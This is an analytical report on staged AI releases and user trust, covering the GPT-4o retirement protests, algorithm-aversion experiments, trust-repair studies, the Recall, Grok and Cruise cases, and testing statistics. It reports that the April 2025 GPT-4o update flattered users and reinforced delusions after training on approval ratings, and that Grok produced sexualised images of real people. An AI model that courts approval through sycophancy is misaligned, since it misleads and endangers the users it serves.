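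On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, that is still a large number of people. The figure probably also understates demand, since OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers. If the 0.1% is a share of all users, the total includes many who could not choose the model.

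Business customers and universities had more time. According to OpenAI, they kept GPT-4o inside their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. Large organisations can also switch on some older models while they adapt their work to new ones. OpenAI has since given consumers longer warnings too. In May 2026, it announced 30 days' notice for one old model and 90 days' notice for another.

### Attachment to GPT-4o and trust in OpenAI

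The February retirement came with two weeks' notice and a replacement that OpenAI had adjusted in response to complaints, yet it prompted more posts than the sudden removal in August. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that posting peaked around the retirement. This does not show that notice makes matters worse, because by February the protesters were organised, they had won once before, and this time the decision was final. Some may also have thought that 15 days was too short to count as "plenty" of notice.

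Wu used a language model to sort the posts by main theme and, separately, by the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o. Of the posts clear enough to classify by theme, 15% were mainly about OpenAI's handling of the dispute, including whether it had listened, been open and kept people's trust. This was the most common theme, closely followed by experiences with GPT-4o. Of the posts that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust in the model, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship with it.

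Attachment to a model is different from trust in the company that makes it, and the protest showed that users can have one without the other. Someone who is attached to GPT-4o and has come to distrust OpenAI may keep paying OpenAI because no other company offers the model. Only about 2% of the posts Wu classified were mainly about switching to an alternative, but this is not an estimate of how many people left, since those who had quietly moved to a competitor had little reason to post under #keep4o. A company that looked only at its subscriptions could mistake dependence on a model for trust in the company.

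Several grievances against OpenAI were unrelated to the timing of the release. During the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, and a member of its technical staff later wrote publicly that he hoped the model would die soon. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, such remarks damage a company's reputation for goodwill, while breaking a promise to give notice would damage its reputation for integrity, but neither is much evidence of whether its models work.

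OpenAI also saw users' attachment to GPT-4o as a danger. It had already rolled back one version of the model for being too flattering, and it listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's safety improvements. Some of the users most upset by the change may have been the ones OpenAI was most worried about. The same change can make a release safer and less popular, so users' reactions are a poor guide to whether the company deserved more trust.

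### Did people leave ChatGPT?

GPT-5 appeared to be a commercial success, based on Altman's own figures. VentureBeat reported that API traffic doubled within 24 hours, and Futurism quoted him as saying that ChatGPT was reaching a new high in users every day. But API customers are mostly developers, who had not lost a chatbot companion, and the figures cover only the first few days.

Data on the mobile app look worse. Grant, in *ChatGPT hits a soft patch*, found that the number of daily users stopped growing in early September 2025, after two years of strong growth, and that people were opening the app less often and spending less time in it. Grant works for Apptopia, which sells app data to investors. In the United States, average use fell from 28 minutes a day to 20.5 by late October, according to Apptopia's *ChatGPT slowdown; maybe they should have deployed a Vibe Nano Banana?*

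It is hard to blame GPT-5 for this decline, because the 28-minute peak came on 30 July, eight days before the launch. Competitors also released popular new products in the following weeks, and ChatGPT's growth had stalled for a month the previous winter before resuming. To find out whether losing GPT-4o drove people away, OpenAI could compare cancellations among subscribers who had used it heavily with those among equally active subscribers who had preferred other models. OpenAI has the records for this comparison but did not include it in its announcements about GPT-4o.

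## What does a failure after release do to trust, and can it be repaired?

People who see an AI system make a mistake usually trust it less, but in several experiments their trust recovered at least partly once the system performed well again. Apologies and explanations helped in some experiments and made no difference in others. Repairing trust is harder for a company than in an experiment, because customers can leave before the product improves and a regulator may stop the company from operating.

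### Algorithm aversion

Much of this research goes back to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its first experiment, 361 people acted as admissions officers and used real applications to predict how well business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. One group first saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results, a second made 15 predictions themselves and saw how they had done, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's next predictions or their own would determine a cash bonus.

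The model was more accurate than the participants, and choosing it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for relying on themselves. Yet participants who had seen it perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it. The same thing happened in three further experiments. In two of them, participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, and the model's errors were about half as large as theirs.

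*Reproducing the original findings* re-analysed the largest of these experiments, which shows the size of the effect most clearly. Of the 528 people who had not seen the model's predictions, 57% chose the model, compared with 43% of the 508 who had. Whether people had seen their own mistakes made no clear difference to their choices.

Some loss of confidence may have been reasonable, since people who had never seen the model perform could have expected too much of it. In the largest experiment, confidence in the model fell by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. But the resulting choices were worse. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model's and the human's predictions saw the model do better, and most people who were equally confident in both still chose the human.

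The model also stayed the same throughout, and nobody explained its mistakes. These experiments therefore measure how much an error can reduce trust, but provide little evidence about what happens to it when a company repairs its product.

### How general is the effect?

*Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) reports that few later experiments have repeated the part of the design in which people watch an algorithm perform and then decide whether to use it. It cites two studies in which people cut their reliance on an algorithm more sharply than their reliance on a human after bad advice, and six in which people relied on algorithms more after seeing them predict accurately.

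These results can both be right. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that people's trust generally rose as they saw an AI system perform accurately, but dropped just after it did worse than they would have done alone. Whether experience raises or lowers trust overall would then depend on how often the system fails and how long the researchers keep measuring trust.

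Schultze and Darrah, in *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, tried to create ideal conditions for algorithm aversion but found that participants preferred the algorithm's advice. In advice-taking studies, participants make an estimate, receive advice and can move their estimate part of the way towards it. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to rely on the algorithm entirely or not at all, which may be why so many of them rejected it after one mistake. Most chatbot use is closer to taking advice, because people can keep the useful part of an answer and ignore the rest.

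Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person responding to AI would be less favourable than one responding to the alternative about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This average covers attitudes to AI in general, not only reactions to its mistakes. What a system is called can also affect trust after an error. In an experiment on financial predictions, *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures* reported an average post-error trust rating of 67 when the system was called "AI" and 63 when it was called an "algorithm".

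*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured reliance on generative AI in money. In the study, 577 Americans saw an AI tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The last column below shows what that chance would be worth if the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had seen.

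| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Value at the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

More errors lowered the bids, as expected, but by only 6 cents, while the value of using the tool fell by 20 cents. If anything, the bidders reacted too little to its failures. They had to write the instructions themselves, so they may have expected to do worse than the demonstrations regardless of the tool's record. Failures on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones, although Anthis and colleagues had expected them to be more off-putting.

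### Early and late errors

People who use a product in preview are likely to see more of its mistakes than those who start later. If a bad start were hard to recover from, that would be a serious drawback of early release.

In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (2024), Kahr, Rooks and colleagues asked 208 people to judge 14 legal cases before and after receiving an algorithm's advice. An error lowered people's stated trust whether it came early or late, and trust soon recovered in both groups. Their willingness to follow the advice fell significantly only after an early error, and it also recovered. The researchers suggest that a record of good advice makes people more tolerant of an occasional mistake.

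Gill and colleagues found something similar in a rock–paper–scissors game in which an algorithm advised players on their next move. Players used the advice too little after early errors and more after early successes. Those who rejected the advice in one round also tended to reject it in the next, even though the screen showed them what would have happened if they had followed it.

Other studies have found that late errors are worse. In an experiment presented at a student conference of the Berlin University Alliance, people considered an AI system more trustworthy when its error came early, though they followed its advice to the same extent either way. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) cites one robot study in which failures at the end damaged trust most and another in which severe failures at the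 beginning did.

Differences in when researchers measure trust could explain much of this disagreement. Freel and colleagues showed 364 people a classifier sorting 14 images, with at most one mistake, and asked about trust after the last image. By then, people who saw the mistake first had seen 13 correct answers since, while those who saw it last had seen none. An early error can therefore harm trust more than a late one when it happens, but less by the end. Freel and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by ending a demonstration with a success.

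The participants in these experiments also had a reason to stay to the end, whereas a customer who gives up after three bad answers will never see the next ten good ones. Trust could recover among a product's remaining users, as Kahr and colleagues measured, while the company permanently loses the others. A survey of current users would show only the recovery.

### Apologies, explanations and visible improvement

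Most experiments on repairing trust involve robots. Typically, a robot fails at a task it shares with a person, then apologises, explains itself, denies responsibility or promises to do better. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) concludes from earlier work that an apology combined with an explanation is among the most effective responses, and that a specific explanation works better than a vague one. *When Robots Say No* (2025) calls the evidence mixed, and cites an experiment with repeated failures in which no response fully restored trust. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of apologies by AI systems, finds some support for explanations but no consensus.

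Researchers agree more about broken promises. A robot that promises to improve and then fails again loses more trust than one that makes no response. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) adds that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as failures accumulate, and that denying responsibility can be worse than doing nothing. Researchers disagree about what a robot should blame. Accepting fault worked best in some studies, but blaming outside circumstances worked best in one described by *When Robots Say No*. Participants in that study had no way to discover that the excuse was false, so the result may not apply to a company whose users can.

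Evidence about chatbots is thinner. Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025), in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with a mistake in the third. One group saw the model's confidence scores, another saw an explanation of what it could do, and a third had some control over it and could give feedback. Trust dropped immediately after the mistake and recovered at the same rate in all three groups, but more slowly than participants' ratings of the answers' reliability. Some participants said they still distrusted the model after a long run of correct answers. With only about 23 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference between them. Because every group received some form of help, the study also can't show whether any of the three forms worked better than correct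 answers alone.

A company that practises iterative deployment can offer a record of improvement, which a robot's apology can't. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) found that people assume algorithms don't learn from their mistakes, and tested how evidence of learning affects trust. Some of the 400 participants read that an algorithm for assessing personality was right 80% of the time. Others read that it had been right 60% of the time in its first three months, 70% in its first six and 80% in its first year. Average trust was 4.48 out of 7 in the first group and 5.00 in the second, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The same history made no difference to trust in a human psychologist.

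This is the most direct experimental support for the idea that visible correction builds trust, but there is another possible explanation. If the algorithm was right 70% of the time over its first six months and 80% over the whole year, and its workload was steady, it must have been right about 90% of the time in the second half. Participants who noticed this had good reason to trust it more than an algorithm that was right 80% of the time throughout. That doesn't explain why the psychologist gained nothing from the same figures, so beliefs about learning probably played a part. Participants also only read about the mistakes, and might have been less forgiving if the mistakes had affected them.

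Describing an algorithm as "learning" may be enough to produce some of the effect. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five experiments with 1,167 people, who made more use of algorithms described this way. This is a risk to calibrated trust, because a company can add the label without improving the product. Explanations carry the same risk. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found that people trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones when a persuasive explanation came with them.

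A real improvement may go unnoticed. Pareek and colleagues (2024) point out that better accuracy often fails to restore trust fully, and can help only if users can detect it. Publishing error rates might help. In forecasting experiments reported in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic* (2025), guidance showing how accurate people and algorithms were could cancel the effect of feedback on participants' choice between the two.

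### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this version passed the company's safety review. The version did well on OpenAI's standard tests. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users on the new version with those of users on the old one, and people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of them specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it. The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions, a decision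 it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks made it more agreeable. The A/B test also relied on those ratings, along with users' preferences and how much they used the model, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well. A longer test with more users would have measured their approval more precisely, but it would not have shown that pleasing them was the problem.

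OpenAI reacted quickly once the update was public. It monitored use over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI was slower to explain itself. It had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the changes to be subtle. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback but gave little detail. Willison (2025) called that statement "relatively thin" and was delighted when OpenAI published a fuller explanation on 2 May. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, another commentary, also criticised the first statement for suggesting that OpenAI had learned little. These reactions fit the finding that specific explanations work better than vague ones. However,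 the views of two well-informed commentators don't show what most users thought, and few users are likely to have read either of OpenAI's statements.

Nobody knows how many people the update harmed. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* discusses a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and says the problem existed before the update but became much worse because of it. The rollback removed the most flattering version but did not end the wider problem. By July, Georgetown Law had published a *Tech Brief* (2025), partly for policymakers and enforcement agencies, that compared OpenAI's statements with its actions.

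ChatGPT did not obviously lose users. Its daily mobile audience kept growing until early September, according to the Apptopia figures discussed earlier, and some people became so attached to GPT-4o that they protested when OpenAI removed it in August. This is weak evidence about trust, and people who enjoy flattery may not regard it as a failure at all. OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour by a model as a reason to block a launch, to consider an extra test phase for volunteers and to announce even subtle updates. Assuming people judge companies as they judge robots, these promises will help only if OpenAI keeps them.

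### Recall, Grok and Cruise

Microsoft's Recall is a Windows feature that regularly saves screenshots so that users can search for things they have seen. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 and planned to release it a month later on new computers, switched on by default. Security researchers examined early copies and found that Recall stored its records in an unencrypted database that malicious software could read. On 7 June, Microsoft said it would encrypt the records and leave Recall off unless users turned it on. A week later it postponed the release. It began a preview for volunteer testers in November and made Recall generally available in April 2025. Signal's developers still didn't trust it, and in May they changed the messaging app's Windows version to block Recall from capturing messages.

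In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI made it easy for users of its social network, X, to edit pictures with its chatbot, Grok. People used it to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Musk warned that users who made illegal content would face consequences. On 9 January, X limited image requests in public posts to paying subscribers, and about five days later it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation. The European Commission opened its own investigation later that month.

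Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits that California had granted in stages. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The department said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, because officials had not seen footage of the dragging when they met the company the day after the crash. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to show the whole video but had connection problems, and that they had not told the officials about the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 GM stopped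 funding its robotaxi business, citing the cost and growing competition.

| Case | Who had access | Who exposed the fault | Time to the main correction | Clearest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | ChatGPT users, after a small test | OpenAI's monitoring, including user feedback | About four days | No visible loss of users |
| Recall | People with early copies | Outside security researchers | Under three weeks from the announcement | Ten months' delay, and the confidence of some software makers |
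| Grok image editing | Users of X | Victims, other users and journalists | About three weeks | Access to Indonesia for about three weeks and to Malaysia for under two |
| Cruise | Riders in a few cities | Another government agency, according to the DMV | Over three weeks | Permission to operate without a driver in California |

### Did staging limit the damage?

Recall is the clearest case of a delay preventing harm, because Microsoft changed the design before ordinary customers had the feature. Microsoft deserves only part of the credit, because it had planned to release the flawed version to them until outsiders examined an early copy and found the problem. The later preview also helped by letting volunteers test the redesigned version before Microsoft offered it to everyone else.

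OpenAI's small first stage gave it no such protection, because the company misread the result. Staging limits harm only if a bad result at one stage stops the next. A well-run preview of Grok might still have helped little if it allowed this kind of editing, since each person with access could make pictures of any number of women who had never used it. Restricting the tool to subscribers had the same weakness.

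The number of people harmed is a poor guide to what a company loses. Cruise lost its permits after an accident with one victim, while OpenAI exposed a vast number of people to a sycophantic model and kept its business. Much of this difference is legal, because driverless taxis in California need a state permit, which the DMV can suspend, and OpenAI needed no comparable permit to offer ChatGPT.

In AAA's annual surveys, 9% of Americans said they would trust a self-driving car in early 2023, before the Cruise accident, and 9% said so in early 2024, after it. Cruise lost permission to operate, but national trust in the technology did not measurably change, perhaps because so few people trusted it to begin with. Robotaxi riders are far more comfortable with the cars than other people are, but after the suspension Cruise had no driverless service that could win people over.

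### Did disclosure matter more than the error?

Cruise's history doesn't show whether hiding a failure is worse than the failure itself, because the DMV gave both safety and misrepresentation as its reasons for suspending the company. The DMV let Cruise keep operating for three weeks after the accident and suspended it only after seeing the rest of the video. That footage showed officials both that Cruise had hidden part of the accident and that the car had behaved much more dangerously than they had thought. Had Cruise told them about the dragging on the first day, they might still have suspended it, only sooner.

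Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, is a useful but imperfect comparison with Cruise. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck minutes apart because their software mispredicted how the truck would move while being towed. Waymo reported the crashes to the authorities, corrected the software and formally recalled its fleet. In March 2024, California let it expand to Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco area, and that June it ended its waiting list in San Francisco. Waymo was more open with regulators than Cruise had been, but its failure was also much less serious, since nobody was hurt. Its expansion may therefore owe more to its safety record than to its openness.

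In the other cases, openness cannot have mattered as much as the product itself. A full explanation of how Grok came to undress people in pictures would not have satisfied those people while it was still doing so. Microsoft published a detailed account of Recall's new security design, but Signal still blocked Recall because it objected to any software that saved pictures of private messages. Disclosure probably matters most when an authority has to decide whether to let a company continue and depends on that company for the facts, as the DMV did.

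All these cases are famous, which makes them a biased sample. A fault that a company finds in a preview and fixes quietly rarely makes the news, so well-known failures make staged release look less effective than it is. Nobody can count the failures that companies have successfully hidden, so the known cases probably also exaggerate how often dishonesty is punished. Researchers could correct for this by starting from reports that companies must file whether or not anyone notices the incident. American regulators already require such reports for many crashes involving automated vehicles.

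## How much safety review should come before release?

A company needs a longer safety review when a product's faults could do serious harm and it couldn't withdraw the product afterwards. It can release sooner when a small first stage would reveal the faults with little harm. Some economists have recommended releasing AI quickly and others have recommended delay, largely because they make different assumptions about how people find out that a product is harmful. A company that waits may also lose customers to a competitor that releases sooner.

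### Rare failures in testing and in use

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 conversations. Testers who run 5,000 conversations have only about a 4.9% chance of seeing the failure at least once, because the chance that all 5,000 go well is 0.99999 to the power of 5,000, or about 95.1%.

The table compares that test with a longer one and with two kinds of release, assuming a full release brings 100 million conversations a day.

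| Stage | Conversations | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short test | 5,000 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| Long test | 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| One day's release to 1% of users | 1 million | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| One day's full release | 100 million | 1,000 | Practically certain |

Opening the chatbot to 1% of users would reveal the failure almost as surely as opening it to everyone. If the company took a week to notice and fix it, the 1% release would produce about 70 dangerous answers, compared with about 7,000 for the full release. The long test would spare the public nearly all of these answers, but at five minutes per conversation, 50 reviewers would need about 12 weeks to finish it. They could read the short test's 5,000 conversations in about a day.

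These figures assume that somebody recognises every failure. If users report only one in 20, the company can expect a report every two days on average from the 1% stage. It would have a 39% chance of hearing about the problem on the first day and a 97% chance within a week. A wrong drug dose that looks plausible might never produce a report. Some faults can look like successes, as when users approved of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in tests before its release.

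The figures are also based on the assumption that failures occur independently across conversations, but some people may be much more likely to encounter them. If only one user in 1,000 is vulnerable to this failure, and it happens in one in 100 of that person's conversations, the overall rate is still one in 100,000. But if the company collects its 5,000 test conversations from 50 testers who hold 100 each, it will probably have no vulnerable tester, and its chance of seeing the failure drops from 4.9% to about 3.1%. If the failure occurs only in a language that none of the testers speak, they have no chance of finding it.

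Skilled testers can do much better than these figures because they don't have to wait for a failure to turn up. If they know what failure to look for and can provoke it on average once in every 1,000 attempts, they have a 99.3% chance of triggering it at least once in 5,000 attempts. More testing of this kind is worthwhile for dangers that a company can foresee, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. It helps less with faults that nobody has thought of, which are the main reason to have a small public release first.

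The count of failures also doesn't measure their severity. It may be acceptable to discover a fault through ten rude replies a day, but not through ten answers that each help someone make a weapon. Releasing to 1% of users first offers little protection against that kind of harm, because a criminal needs only one account. The company has to deal with such dangers before release, or choose its first users by who they are instead of at random.

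No amount of review removes all the risk. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that safety engineers expect human error and can never be certain they have found every source of risk. Somebody must decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, which takes moral as well as technical judgement. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that, under the EU's AI Act, a company's safety team or managers should investigate what society finds acceptable rather than make the moral part of that decision alone. Developers of the newest AI models cannot look up an approved threshold in a technical standard, as engineers in older industries often can.

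### What a run without errors can prove

The same arithmetic shows how much a company can learn from a test with no failures. If a system fails at a rate *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. After 100 trials with no failures, the limit is about 3%, as it is for the passenger who has taken 100 robotaxi rides without an accident. A system with a higher failure rate would get through 100 trials without a failure less than one time in 20.

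One example is a pilot in Utah, where an AI system from Nolla Health has been issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit since 5 October 2026. It chooses from a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, from Becker's Hospital Review (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

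If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3%. If they find none in all 500, it is about 0.6%, and a single error would raise it to just under 1%. During the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it, but during the second, the patient may already be using the treatment when the physician spots the mistake.

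These limits cover only errors that the reviewers notice. If physicians catch half of the system's errors, 500 cases with no recorded error are compatible with a true error rate of about 1.2%. Physicians may miss some errors because they get used to approving the system's decisions. They may be unable to catch others because they have the same incomplete information as the AI system, for instance when a patient forgets to mention an allergy.

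The rule of three also assumes that the system stays the same. If Nolla Health changed its AI after the 300th patient, only the last 200 cases would be direct evidence about the new version, and the limit would be 1.5% instead of 0.6%. In iterative deployment generally, frequent updates let a company correct faults quickly, but each update makes the earlier safety record less informative. Rerunning old cases on the new version reduces this problem, but shows only how it handles situations that have already come up.

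Whether a 0.6% error rate is good enough depends on the medicine. It would be worrying for a blood thinner, but most mistakes with an acne cream will do limited harm. Utah restricted the system to a few mild treatments, which made it possible to learn from a small number of cases without much danger.

Utah had earlier approved two pilots in which AI only renews existing prescriptions, and both involve more review. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a pilot by the company Doctronic that covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. The other pilot, by Legion Health, covers psychiatric patients who are stable on a treatment plan.

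| Pilot | Cases checked before the prescription goes out | Cases checked afterwards | Upper limit after the first stage, if no errors | Upper limit after both stages, if no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla Health, new acne prescriptions | 100 | 400 | 3% | 0.6% |
| Doctronic, renewals | 250 | 1,000 | 1.2% | 0.24% |
| Legion Health, renewals | 250 | 1,000 | 1.2% | 0.24% |

Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's account of the Doctronic pilot, describes the first stage as 250 renewals for each class of drug. That is a much stronger test than 250 in total, because a system that handles blood-pressure pills well may still make mistakes with antidepressants. Afterwards, reviewers check a random sample of about 10% of renewals. If ten of the next 10,000 renewals were wrong, a 10% sample would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of them.

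PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases for Legion Health to continue, which allows up to four disagreements. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would still have about a 13% chance of passing. The company must then reach 99% agreement over the next 1,000 cases, according to DevStyleR, which is much harder to do by luck. Setting the pass mark in advance also prevents the company or the state from deciding, after seeing the results, that a disappointing figure was good enough. But agreement doesn't guarantee a correct decision, since the AI and the physician can both be wrong.

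### When economists recommend waiting

The Utah pilots concern one narrow product. Economists have asked more broadly how quickly a society should adopt AI when nobody knows how much harm it will do. Their answers depend on whether people learn about the harm by waiting or by using the technology, and on whether they can stop using it afterwards.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for going slowly. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster happens, some sectors that have already switched cannot go back. Their example is schools, which might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less. A sector should switch only when the extra output is greater than the expected loss from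 getting stuck. That loss depends on the current probability of a disaster, the probability that the sector can't switch back, and the damage that would follow.

In this model, the longer a technology goes without a disaster, the less likely one becomes. Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example starts with a 20% chance that the technology will prove disastrous, in which case the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, the chance that it is still to come falls to about 8%. They calculate that it would be best to spread adoption over about 40 years if the new technology improves at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves at 3.8%. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because, in the model, a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also places more of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay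 gives up relatively little.

These periods are illustrations, not forecasts. They are based on the assumption that a disaster would do damage worth one to five times the output of each sector using the technology. The case for waiting also depends on society learning about the danger over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people about misuse, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. They also acknowledge that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse.

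Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that people discover harm only through real use. The chance of discovering it in the first period equals the share of people using the product. If half of them use a harmful product, there is a 50% chance that they discover the harm in that period.

A made-up example shows why this favours speed. Suppose a product brings £10 million of benefits in each of two periods but has a 25% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does £42 million of damage in each period. If no harm appears in the first period, everyone gets the product in the second. The table shows the total expected gain, without discounting the second period.

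| Who gets the product first | Gain if it can be withdrawn | Gain if it can't be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, in either period | £0 | £0 |
| Half of the users | £3.25 million | £1.25 million |
| Everyone | £7 million | −£1 million |
| 1% of users, if they are certain to reveal any harm | £7.5 million | £7.4 million |

Releasing the product to everyone loses £0.5 million on average in the first period, because the expected damage of £10.5 million exceeds the benefit. But the company learns for certain whether the product is harmful. If it can withdraw a harmful product, the second period is worth £7.5 million on average, which more than makes up for the loss. If it can't, releasing to everyone is the worst choice in the table, and releasing to half is better than either extreme of Gans's model.

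Unlike Gans's model, the last row assumes that a very small group is enough to reveal the harm. A staged release is then better than both a full release and no release, and it hardly matters whether the first users can give up the product. This assumption is reasonable for faults that appear in individual conversations, such as the dangerous answer in the earlier example, but much less so for harms that emerge only when a product is widespread. For example, a small trial won't show how chatbots affect a school system in which every student has one.

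According to Gans, testing before release works well for products such as medicines and building materials, which behave much the same in tests and in use, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still affect society once everyone is using it. For such products, Gans argues, wider use reveals problems sooner.

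But some harms take so long to appear that early release would reveal them only after a great deal of damage. In a commentary for Business & Finance, Gans recalled the inventor Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol and the refrigerant Freon. Both worked well, but governments eventually banned them, after lead had poisoned people and Freon had damaged the ozone layer.

### Who decides whether to expand access

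A company might learn that its product harms other people and still keep selling it. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) therefore ask how a government should regulate a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society and suffers only part of any harm. They propose that a regulator first decide whether the product can go straight to everyone or needs a beta test with a limited number of users. After the test, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to approve a wider release or order the company to withdraw the product.

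This is staged release in which the regulator, rather than the company, decides whether to expand. Guerreiro and colleagues don't recommend it for every product. If the regulator is fairly sure the risk is low, the product can go to everyone at once. If nobody could reverse even the first stage, the regulator in their model has no reason to require a test and can only allow the product or forbid it.

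The usual alternative is to let companies release what they like and make them pay for the damage. In the model, this works perfectly if developers and society agree about the risk, but it fails if developers are too optimistic. Suppose a company expects £5 million in profit from a product that could cause £100 million of damage. If the true chance of damage is 10%, the expected cost is £10 million, so the company should not release the product. A company that believes the chance is 1% expects to pay only £1 million, so it goes ahead. A company that estimates the risk correctly may also go ahead if it has only £20 million to lose, because it then expects to pay £2 million and victims bear the rest.

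Taxing companies in advance according to how optimistic they are doesn't solve the problem either, because a company could pay less by pretending to be more worried than it is. A regulator that requires a test and controls what happens afterwards doesn't need to know what the company believes.

The recommendation has changed as the model has developed. In the 2023 version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles concluded that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough by itself, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. Both versions favour testing before full release, but the later one would shift a government's effort from courts towards regulators. The 2026 model also evaluates outcomes using society's estimate of the risk. If that estimate is too pessimistic and the developer's optimism is closer to the truth, the regulator will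 hold back useful products.

The model also bears on OpenAI's claim that safety research has made its systems more commercially useful. Customers in the model pay less for a product the more they expect it to harm them, but harm to other people doesn't affect what they pay. They also can't put pressure on a company over harm they don't recognise, such as gradually losing a skill by relying on a chatbot. So even if careful review earned customers' trust and raised sales, the company would still have too little reason to protect bystanders.

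### Testing time and competition

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

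Both accounts could be true. Software can run 300,000 conversations and check the answers far faster than 50 people can, so a short test today may cover more cases than a long one did in 2023. But automated checks mostly find the problems they were designed to find. If people needed two months to discover what GPT-4 could do, they may also need time to think of new ways to misuse its successors. The number of days is therefore a poor measure of a review unless one also knows what the testers did and found.

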